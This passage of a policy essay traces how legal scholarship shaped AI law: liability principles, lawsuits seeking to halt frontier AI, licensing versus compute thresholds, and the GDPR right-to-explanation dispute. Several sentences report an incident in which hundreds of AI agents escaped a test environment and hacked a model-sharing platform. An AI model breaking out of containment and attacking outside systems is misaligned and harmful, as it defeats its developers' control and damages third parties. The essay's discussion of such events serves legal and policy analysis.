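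The listed participants in the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* include Kevin Newsom, the judge who asked ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping", and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group on frontier AI and is now listed under Anthropic. Weil is not on the list. The institute's members can comment on drafts, so a scholar outside the project has less chance to change the wording than an AI company's lawyer who is part of it.

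The project was still under way in December 2026, and only members and participants could read its working documents. The institute is writing Principles, which are partly recommendations, so judges may give them less weight than a Restatement. Still, judges facing their first lawsuit over a rogue AI agent would have few precedents, and a text that other judges had helped to revise would be an obvious source to consult.

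### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

Four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The groups asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They also want to bar AI systems from researching more capable ones on their own (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

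The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Under this law, judges can order a company to stop such a practice or return money, but they can't award damages. The groups therefore ask a court to forbid frontier development, whereas Weil wants courts to put a price on its risks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against interference with public health or safety. Their unfair competition claim faces an early obstacle because private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

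None of the complaint's first 15 footnotes cites a law review. Ten cite news organisations, three cite documents by OpenAI, Anthropic or Sam Altman, and two cite an article from a Stanford economics institute. A Google DeepMind paper on the dangers of advanced AI is cited only through a *Fortune* article about it.

Complaints mainly set out facts, so they normally cite little scholarship. Executives' warnings about their own products are powerful evidence that they knew of the risks. The plaintiffs' lawyers may cite scholarship later, when the companies ask the court to dismiss the case. One of them works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, so the plaintiffs probably have access to people who know the literature.

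California's attorney general has sued OpenAI under the same statute with a more conventional argument. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an attack in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

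The two complaints reflect the same disagreement as the scholarship on negligence and strict liability. The attorney general blames OpenAI for failing to take precautions, so the court can decide the case by examining what the company did. The nonprofits argue that no developer has a reliable way to control its systems, so precautions can't make frontier development safe enough to continue. A judge would have to accept that much broader claim about the technology to rule for them. Bot Mutiny reported that none of the defendants had filed a response by 13 November.

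## Licensing agencies and compute thresholds: two proposals compared

Liability makes developers pay after their systems cause harm. Two other proposals would have governments step in sooner. One is a public agency that must approve an AI system before anyone may release it, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The other is a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation above which a developer takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities.

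Legal scholars developed the idea of a licensing agency in law reviews, while policy researchers and AI company staff developed compute thresholds in papers on arXiv. By the end of 2025 the European Union, California and New York had enacted compute thresholds, but no American legislature had required approval before release. The place of publication does not seem to fully explain this difference, because one of the early papers on thresholds also offered licensing as an option, and lawmakers left that part out.

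### An FDA for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed a federal agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers showed they were safe and effective. Tutt was then a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

The agency would first sort algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain, and would leave most of them alone. For the dangerous ones, it would set a performance standard and agree with the developer on studies to test whether the algorithm met it. It would then approve the algorithm, reject it, or approve it only for some uses. A driving system might be approved as cruise control on highways but not in towns, and a company that marketed it for towns would face penalties.

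One of Tutt's sample standards requires a self-driving car to have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95 percent statistical confidence. Even a car that never had a fatal accident would need to drive about 265 million miles to prove this. The standard is demanding but clear, because officials already know how often human drivers kill people. They have no such figure for a chatbot that might help someone make a virus, and a chatbot has no single intended use for an agency to test.

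Tutt's main evidence is the history of the FDA. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an untested medicine dissolved in a poison, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress let the FDA review drugs before sale. Another company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, but it had already distributed the drug widely, which was legal as long as doctors called the work an experiment. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects around the world, and Congress then required controlled trials. Tutt hoped that Congress would regulate algorithms before a comparable disaster, but this history suggests that it acts afterwards.

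Arbel and colleagues cited Tutt in 2024 and took the idea further, proposing that approval be required before development as well as release, with oversight of a system's design, objectives, training and testing. One of their examples is a mistake at OpenAI, where a code change reversed the sign of a model's reward. The model learned to write what people had rated lowest, which was sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Arbel and colleagues would treat this as a major accident. That seems excessive for a small experimental model, but a similar mistake in a much more capable one could do damage before anyone asked for permission to release it.

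Arbel and colleagues give legislative drafters less detail than Tutt did. They suggest that licence applicants might have to justify their systems on grounds such as safety, accuracy and transparency, but they don't say how safe a system must be or exactly which systems would need a licence. They chose to set out general principles rather than write draft legislation.

### Duties that start at a number

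*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from three problems with general-purpose models. They can have dangerous abilities that nobody planned, their developers can't reliably stop people from misusing them, and copies spread quickly. Within a week of Meta giving researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, users had posted it on several websites.

Under the scheme, a developer would test a model for dangerous abilities during and immediately after training, let outside experts examine it, and then follow release rules that depended on the results. The developer could freely release a model with no severe risks. If the tests left significant doubt, the developer would monitor the model closely for perhaps a year. A model that could help design vaccines but also more dangerous viruses would need strong safeguards and limits on its use. If nobody could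 control a model's severe risks, the developer would withhold it, store it securely, and consider deleting it. Developers would repeat a lighter assessment every few months, because users keep finding ways to make a model do more.

The government would have three jobs: bringing together experts and other interested groups to write safety standards, collecting information from developers, and enforcing the standards. For enforcement, Anderljung and colleagues considered fines by a regulator and a requirement that developers get a licence to release a model, and possibly to develop one. They compared release licences to the approval of medicines, as Tutt had. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and might be too burdensome for the models of 2023.

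A regulator that wants to act before training starts also needs to know in advance which models the rules cover. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities at that point, but developers do plan how much computation they will use. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested a threshold of, for example, 10^26 operations. It would be simple and objective, and a developer that could afford that much computation could probably also afford to comply. They stressed that they had no definite recommendation, and at one point wrote the figure as "(say) 1E26". There they used it to exempt smaller models, so that universities and small companies would know the rules did not apply to them.

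### How to estimate training compute

These operations are additions and multiplications. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of the six process the token, and four calculate how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10^25.

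A regulator can check the figure against the hardware. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40 percent of that speed for 65 days. That also comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold of 10^25 but only about a third of the American threshold of 10^26.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the calculation should include only that fraction. Developers also keep training a model after the first run, and California's law counts this extra training. If the developer in the example used another 7 × 10^25 operations to improve the model's reasoning, the total would pass 10^26.

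Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because better methods get more ability out of the same computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using only 1.25 × 10^25, far below the American threshold. They suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula. They also noted that a developer could publish a model just below the threshold and someone else could train it further. Sara Hooker, one of the paper's 24 authors, wrote a paper on the limits of compute thresholds the following year.

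### From an appendix into statutes

Five of six official texts use compute to decide whom they cover. The sixth, the Illinois law, applies to large developers of frontier models.

| Text | Who it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Models above 10^26 operations | Tell the federal government about training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
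| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose models above 10^25, plus others the Commission names | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Models above 10^26 that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, a means of shutting the model down, outside audits | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Models above 10^26, with most duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | In force |
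| New York RAISE Act | Models above 10^26, from developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newest laws.

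*Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July 2023, before all six. Biden's order followed three months later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but this is weak evidence that its drafters borrowed from the paper. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25, so anyone who wanted a round figure above every existing model would have chosen 10^26. SB 1047's second condition, the $100 million cost threshold, matches the paper a little more closely, since Anderljung and colleagues had calculated that 10^26 operations would cost nearly that much or more. But a drafter could have calculated this from the same public prices.

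The idea of using compute wasn't new either. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, who told a congressional committee in April 2023 that the country needed a licensing regime and mentioned the amount of computation behind a model. Their paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, may have helped to settle the American compute threshold, but the texts alone can't prove it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, cited it in footnotes alongside the AI Act and Biden's order. By then a legislator's assistant could have found the main duties in any of the three.

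The American state laws follow the paper most closely on giving regulators information, through published documents and incident reports. They differ from it on who sets the standards. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation would probably not be enough, and wanted experts, academics and consumer representatives to help write standards that could later become binding. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework and requires the developer to follow it, so a developer with a weak framework can comply more easily than one with a strict framework.

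The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was an early test of these laws. OpenAI reported it to the public and to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. The title suggests that LawAI is not certain the EU Act requires such reports.

### What California's experts cited

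Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then asked experts to recommend a framework for a new law, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. They produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose reference list gives some idea of what they relied on. The first 87 entries, from a 1991 court case to a newspaper article by Ellen Nakashima, divide as follows.

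| Type of source | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on AI and computing, including preprints | 25 | 29% |
| Laws, bills, court documents and official reports | 16 | 18% |
| Reports by think tanks, universities and nonprofits | 13 | 15% |
| Journals in other fields, such as medicine, and general science journals | 12 | 14% |
| News and magazines | 7 | 8% |
| Books and theses | 7 | 8% |
| Documents from AI companies and industry groups | 6 | 7% |
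| Law reviews | 1 | 1% |

Some entries could go in more than one row, but no reasonable sorting would give law reviews a large share. The list is alphabetical by author, so there is no obvious reason to expect more law professors near the end.

The one law review article, in the *George Washington Law Review*, examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are feasible for AI. Six people, including Cuéllar, worked on both the article and the report, so the experts already knew of the article.

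The list includes neither *Frontier AI Regulation* nor the article by Arbel and colleagues. But three of the threshold paper's authors, Anderljung, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, reviewed the draft report, so the paper may have influenced it in ways that citations don't show.

Kolt, who also co-wrote the paper, didn't review the draft, but the reference list includes a 2024 article on reporting rules that Kolt wrote with Anderljung and others. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the report, had commented on *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper's ideas could have reached the report in several ways that wouldn't show up in a citation count.

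The report advises lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits a law's purpose. It discusses thresholds based on a developer's size, the cost of training, a model's test results and its number of users. Its criticism of relying on compute alone became stronger after outside comments. The report describes SB 1047 as using only the $100 million training cost, but the bill also required 10^26 operations.

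SB 53 kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but added a developer's revenue as a criterion, which fits the advice to look beyond compute. Its opening findings name the working group and endorse the group's principles, which is an unusually clear link between a law and its source. The influence of the group's report on SB 53 is therefore much better documented than the paper's influence on the report.

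### Approval returns in Congress

In late 2026 members of Congress took up the older idea. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

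Schiff's bill resembles Tutt's proposal in requiring approval, but its details are closer to *Frontier AI Regulation*. Tutt wanted one agency with authority over dangerous algorithms of every kind, and wanted to stop states from undercutting it. Schiff's bill covers advanced models, the same class for which *Frontier AI Regulation* had discussed licences, and would leave stronger state laws in place. These resemblances don't show that Schiff's staff had read either work, since people have compared AI regulation to the FDA for years.

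The timing fits Tutt's history of the FDA, in which Congress gave the agency more power after each disaster. A break-in at a software company is far less serious than the deaths of 1937, but it showed lawmakers a frontier model acting outside its developer's control.

### Why the threshold went first

*Frontier AI Regulation* contained both thresholds and licensing, so the venue can't explain why legislators adopted thresholds first. The paper also drew on law. Its authors included O'Keefe, Kolt and two people from the law firm Akin Gump, and at least 13 of its 286 references are to law journals, though none is to Tutt.

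Timing explains more about the reception of Tutt's paper. In 2017 the familiar examples were self-driving cars and a computer that played *Jeopardy!*, and no legislature was drafting rules for general-purpose AI. Anderljung and colleagues published in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act and the White House was preparing an executive order. Arbel and colleagues published in the summer of 2024, after Biden had issued that order and California's legislature had begun work on SB 1047. But timing doesn't explain why lawmakers adopted one part of the 2023 paper and not the other.

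A compute threshold is easier to draft than a licensing law. It fits in one sentence, which the next legislature can copy. A licensing law needs an agency, a budget, expert staff, deadlines, appeals and a test for deciding when a model is safe enough. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that reliable tests for dangerous abilities were still at an early stage.

Industry preference probably mattered too. In California, Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, which used the same compute figure. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which required shutdown controls and outside audits and which OpenAI and other companies had opposed. He signed SB 53, which mainly required developers to publish and follow their own plans and which Anthropic had endorsed. A compute threshold was evidently not enough to get a bill enacted. New York's proposal also lost its yearly audits before it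 became law.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the working group's report came out between the two bills and gave Newsom a reason to sign the second. Companies have not always opposed licensing. Anderljung and colleagues cite Microsoft's policy plan and statements at a May 2023 Senate hearing among the calls for it. They also warn that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, so a large developer might have reason to want one. Public opinion is a poor explanation for the absence of licensing. In a 2022 poll that the paper cites, 52 percent of Americans supported having an FDA-like regulator approve some AI systems.

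Access to officials is the hardest explanation to test. Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an AI company among their affiliations, and several later advised California. But Salib and Geistfeld, both law professors, reviewed the same draft report. Arbel also wrote for policy readers, in a Lawfare essay that the University of Alabama School of Law mentions in *Professor Arbel Comments on Artificial Intelligence*. Tutt worked in the Justice Department, but no agency resulted.

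### What two cases can show

Two cases are too few to separate the five explanations, especially when the proposals differ in age, subject and detail as well as in venue. They do show that a proposal can fall short even if it is published first, as Tutt's was, or in a technical venue, as the licensing proposal was. Comparisons within each case are more informative than comparing the two, and they suggest that proposals do better when they impose light duties and are easy to draft into law. The result could also change if Congress passes Schiff's bill, because approval before release would then have reached federal law, though after nine years or more.

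Tutt's article relies on *Making Credit Safer*, a 2008 law review article in which Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren argued for a single agency to protect borrowers. This third case makes law reviews look more effective, because Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. By then the financial crisis had made the problem obvious, and Warren was leading the panel that oversaw the bank bailout for Congress. A law review proposal for a new agency can evidently become law within about two years, but Warren had both a crisis and access to officials, and we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

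## The right to an explanation: a European case history

Scholars can still influence how a law is interpreted after it is passed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. European scholars spent years arguing over whether it gives people a right to an explanation when a computer refuses them credit or a job. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the dispute in a case it decided in February 2025. The case also provides unusually good evidence of scholarship reaching a court, because the Court's legal adviser published an opinion with footnotes.

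### The disputed provisions

The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A company may make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person agrees. The argument was about these passages:

| Passage | Disputed words | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13–15 | People must receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the "envisaged consequences" | Binding |
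| Article 22(3) | People can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and "contest the decision" | Binding |
| Recital 71 | People should have the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" | Guidance for reading the articles |

Articles 13 and 14 require the company to provide the information without being asked, around the time it collects the data. Article 15 lets people ask for it whenever they like, including after a refusal.

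### A workshop paper names a right

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), both at Oxford, wrote *EU regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* for a workshop at ICML. They told machine-learning researchers that the new law would let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Their legal argument took only a few sentences. They were more interested in the technical problem. Standard methods find correlations without showing why they hold, and neural networks combine inputs in ways people can't easily follow. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, for example whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority.

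The first version of Goodman and Flaxman's paper quoted the wrong law. The main provision it quoted, "Article 11", comes from a companion directive on police and criminal justice data, which the European Parliament adopted on the same day as the GDPR. The provision begins "Member States shall provide", which is how the EU words a directive, an instruction to governments to pass their own laws. The paper itself explains that the GDPR is not a directive. Both laws have a recital that mentions an explanation, so the mistake barely affected the argument. Goodman and Flaxman later cited the GDPR's own articles and based the right on Articles 13 and 14 instead of a recital.

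The idea spread quickly. According to the paper's main critics, *Wired*, *Forbes*, a House of Commons committee, a European Parliament committee and the British data protection regulator had all made similar claims by early 2017. Some of these officials may have read the recital themselves, so the list doesn't show how many got the idea from Goodman and Flaxman.

### The case against the right

Those critics, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), also worked at Oxford. They posted *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* on SSRN in January 2017, and *International Data Privacy Law*, a peer-reviewed journal, published it later that year. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. A credit agency can tell people in advance what kinds of data it uses and what its scores are for, but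 it can explain why someone's score was low only after scoring them.

Wachter and colleagues argued that the binding text requires only the general kind of explanation. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a particular decision, but the CJEU had held that a recital "cannot in itself constitute" a legal rule. Article 22(3) lists safeguards but doesn't include explanation. The omission appeared deliberate, because the Parliament had proposed putting an explanation in the binding article, but the final text mentioned it only in the recital, as the Council, which represents national governments, had suggested.

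Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 was harder to dismiss because people can use it after a decision. Against it, the critics relied on the word "envisaged", which refers to the future, and on most countries' narrow reading of a similar right in a 1995 directive. They called the right that remained a "right to be informed".

The drafting history is good evidence about Article 22 but much weaker evidence about Article 15, which has its own wording and purpose. Wachter and colleagues admitted that the wording of Article 15 didn't settle the question, and they accepted that courts might one day read a right to explanation into Article 22.

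### The case for it

Selbst and Powles replied in the same journal at the end of 2017 with *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They thought both Oxford papers had neglected the most important words, "meaningful information about the logic involved". In their view, these words create a right to explanation, whatever one calls it, and Recital 71 need not be binding to support that reading.

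They proposed a functional test based on what the information allows a person to do. The information should be clear to someone without technical training and good enough for that person to contest the decision or judge whether to sue for discrimination. They didn't want the law to prescribe one form of explanation. For example, requiring companies to list the main factors in a decision could prevent them from using a neural network that they could explain usefully in another way.

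Selbst and Powles also had a technical objection. Most trained models of the time always gave the same output for the same input, so a complete account of the system, together with an applicant's data, would explain the applicant's result. This weakens the distinction between explaining systems and explaining decisions, but doesn't remove it. Nobody in the debate thought that the GDPR required a complete account, and applicants who learned from a summary that a lender considers income and debt still wouldn't know why it refused them.

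They were especially annoyed by their opponents' title, which denied that a right to explanation existed even though the article accepted a limited one. They predicted that the first company sued would cite the title to avoid explaining anything.

Selbst and Powles were right to worry about how busy readers would summarise the dispute. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019), a paper about the design of computer systems, told engineers that the second Oxford group had found the GDPR inadequate partly because people could seek an explanation only after a decision. The group had argued almost the opposite, that the binding text gives people general information but no explanation of a decision already made. Selbst and Powles did present their own argument to computer scientists, at a 2018 conference on fairness and accountability.

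Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought a right to explanation might not help much even if it existed. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* they warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that few have the time or knowledge to use, so they get no real remedy. They wanted more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and organisations that could act on users' behalf.

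### Explaining a refusal without explaining the model

Two of the critics, Wachter and Mittelstadt, then worked with Chris Russell, a machine-learning researcher, to propose a kind of explanation that companies could give without revealing how their models worked. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the three argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but that companies should explain their automated decisions anyway. The student-edited *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published the article in 2018.

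A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a person to get another result. In the article's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because they earned £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000.

Here is how a lender might arrive at that answer, using an invented scoring rule. The lender gives two points for each £1,000 of income and three for each year at the current address, takes away four for each £1,000 of debt, and lends to anyone with at least 80 points. The applicant earns £30,000, has lived at the same address for two years and owes £4,000. The score is 60 + 6 − 16 = 50, so the applicant needs 30 more points. Three possible changes would provide them:

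| Change | New score | Distance from the applicant's real situation |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £45,000 | 90 + 6 − 16 = 80 | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 |
| Earn £37,000 and repay all the debt | 74 + 6 − 0 = 80 | 7 ÷ 10 + 4 ÷ 4 = 1.7 |
| Stay at the address for ten more years | 60 + 36 − 16 = 80 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 |

Pounds and years aren't directly comparable, so the method divides each change by how much that factor typically varies among applicants. The example assumes a typical variation of £10,000 for income, £4,000 for debt and four years for time at an address. Raising income to £45,000 gives the smallest total, 1.5, so the lender tells the applicant that they would have got the loan with that income.

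For complicated models, a computer has to search for the answer. It looks for the altered applicant x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered applicant, y′ is the score needed, and d is the distance from the real applicant x. The computer raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to y′. The applicant never sees the formula, and the lender needs to know only how the model's output changes, not why.

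The example also shows the method's weaknesses. The applicant learns nothing about the points for time at an address. If the lender also deducted points for living in a poor neighbourhood, an explanation about income would not reveal it. The closest change may also be the least practical, since repaying £4,000 could be easier than getting a 50 percent raise. Wachter and colleagues recognised this last problem and suggested that several different counterfactuals would often be more useful than only the closest one.

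### Use by regulators and researchers

The British data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, included counterfactuals among the methods in their 2020 guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The idea probably came through the institute, which had funded the article and had ties to all three of its authors. The EU's data protection regulators had issued guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. They told companies to find simple ways to give the reasons for a decision or the criteria behind it, but the passages that the CJEU later relied on don't mention counterfactuals.

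Machine-learning researchers used the idea more extensively and worked on its weaknesses. In 2019 Berk Ustun and colleagues developed a way to search only for changes a person could make, ruling out changes such as becoming younger. In 2020 Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues extended the formula to produce a varied set of counterfactuals instead of one. A proposal in a student-edited law journal can therefore catch on among computer scientists, at least when a computer scientist co-wrote it and it includes a formula they can program.

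### A €10 phone contract

The case that reached the CJEU began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as too great a risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

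An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken Article 15, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, saying that the company had told CK enough. A second court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the values the company had assigned her and, for comparison, information about at least 25 similar people. That court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

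In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and the result it reached for them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. A company also can't refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated to explain.

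The judges added that a national court could find it enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation. A national court might therefore decide that the lender in the invented example could comply by telling the applicant about the £45,000.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this blanket rule. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

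The critics were right that Recital 71 doesn't create a right on its own, since the judges used it only to help interpret Article 15, but they were wrong about what Article 15 requires. The outcome is closest to the position of Selbst and Powles, who had based the right on the same words and wanted an explanation people could use to contest a decision.

### The scholarship in the opinion

The judgment cites no academic work. It refers to earlier judgments, the EU regulators' guidelines and the opinion of the Advocate General, a member of the Court who publishes independent, non-binding advice before the judges decide. CJEU judgments almost never cite scholarship, but Advocates General often do, so the American method of counting citations in judgments would make European scholars appear to have no influence.

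Richard de la Tour's opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024) cites twelve academic works on explanation and data protection. One footnote lists nine of them, including those by Goodman and Flaxman; Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi; Selbst and Powles; and Edwards and Veale. The two papers that started the dispute appear only in that list. He cites the *AI Magazine* version of Goodman and Flaxman's article, so an argument first made at a machine-learning workshop reached the EU's highest court, though only as one of several views.

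He made more use of Selbst and Powles, citing the same page of their article twice, once to support reading "meaningful information" functionally and once to support the view that companies needn't send people information that only experts can understand. He cited a book chapter by Tiago Cabral when he wrote that people have "a genuine right to an explanation". The judges then adopted that sentence almost word for word and credited the opinion, but not Cabral.

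Selbst and Powles's article does well on the three tests of influence that earlier sections applied to American cases: it came first, its functional test is fairly distinctive, and the footnotes show how it reached the Advocate General. But he might have reached the same view without it. European courts routinely interpret provisions by their purpose, another Advocate General had relied on the regulators' guidelines to propose a similar reading in 2023, and the CJEU had already linked the right to information with the right to contest a decision.

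There is less evidence that the counterfactuals article influenced the court, although the judgment contains something very like its proposal. Richard de la Tour didn't cite the article, and he suggested something different, that anonymised examples of similar cases might help people understand a decision. The judges may have taken the counterfactual idea from the parties, the governments that submitted arguments, an assistant or their own reading. The judge who prepared the case, Thomas von Danwitz, is a former law professor. By 2025 the idea was so common in computer science that someone could have suggested it without knowing where it came from.

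### The right in the AI Act

The EU has since put a right to explanation into a binding article, Article 86 of the AI Act. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* discusses Article 86 alongside the GDPR's provisions.

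Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it applies even when a human makes the final decision, but narrower in that it covers only listed uses and only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Parliament proposed it after failing to get a right to an explanation into the binding text of the GDPR. Years of argument over the GDPR probably made that gap well known to the drafters, but the text of Article 86 doesn't show which scholars they had read.

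### How far the case applies to AI safety

Scholars had room to influence the outcome because "meaningful information" is vague. Some of the AI Act's rules for the most capable models are also vague, unlike a compute threshold, which leaves a court little to interpret. For example, developers must reduce systemic risks, but the Act doesn't say how far. If the European Commission fined a developer for doing too little, the developer could challenge the fine in the EU's courts, and an Advocate General might eventually look for articles on what the duty means.

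The GDPR dispute suggests that such articles would do best to start from the wording of the law and offer a test that a judge can apply. But nearly nine years passed between the workshop paper and the judgment. The answer was still useful because credit scoring had changed slowly, whereas a ruling on frontier models could come several generations after the models in dispute.

The right to an explanation offers little protection against dangerous capabilities. CK knew that a company had refused her, had a right to ask why, and could go to court when the answer was poor. People threatened by a model that can help design a virus have received no decision and may not know that the model exists. Counterfactuals don't help much either, because they show how one person's result depends on a few facts. To find out what a frontier model can do, experts have to test it extensively before anyone is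 hurt. The impact assessments and outside review that Edwards and Veale prefer suit that problem better than an individual right does.

The ruling on trade secrets may be more useful. AI developers will probably also object that safety disclosures would expose their secrets. The CJEU's answer was that a regulator or court should see the information first, which would suit many of those disputes and, for instance, the invented law professor's sealed copies of models. But the judges based that answer on a person's fundamental right to data protection, so a regulator who wanted to inspect a model for dangerous capabilities would need a different legal basis.

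## How accurately technical ideas arrive

Officials who rely on an article about AI usually have to take its technical claims on trust. Suppose a committee report says that AI agents can complete an eight-hour programming task, and cites a preprint. The claim could go wrong in four ways:

- The preprint may not exist.
- It may exist but have tested only one-hour tasks.
- Its authors may have meant that the agents succeed half the time, while legislators imagine an employee who nearly always finishes the job.
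- The claim may have been true when the committee's staff wrote it but be out of date when the legislature votes.

Law review cite-checkers are good at catching invented sources but less reliable at catching sources that don't support the sentence they're cited for. They can do little about words that change meaning or facts that go out of date.

### Invented sources in official documents

In May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published a report on children's health. Reporters from the news outlet NOTUS spent five days going through its 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. They found that seven of the cited papers did not exist, as Dyer (2025) recounts in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*.

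*‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025), an article in NOTUS, describes how the White House replaced all seven invented references in the report after its press secretary called the problems "formatting issues". It replaced five with completely different works and two with real studies by the researchers named in the original references. If a reference can be swapped for a different work without changing the argument, the argument probably didn't come from the reference. The corrections also introduced new errors, according to Dyer.

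South Africa's government also cited invented sources in a draft AI policy. It published the draft for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April, after the news outlet News24 found the invented sources in the reference list. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the failure was "not a mere technical issue", in a statement carried by allAfrica's *South Africa*. He thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). ITWeb reported that a government notice formally withdrew the draft on 12 June.

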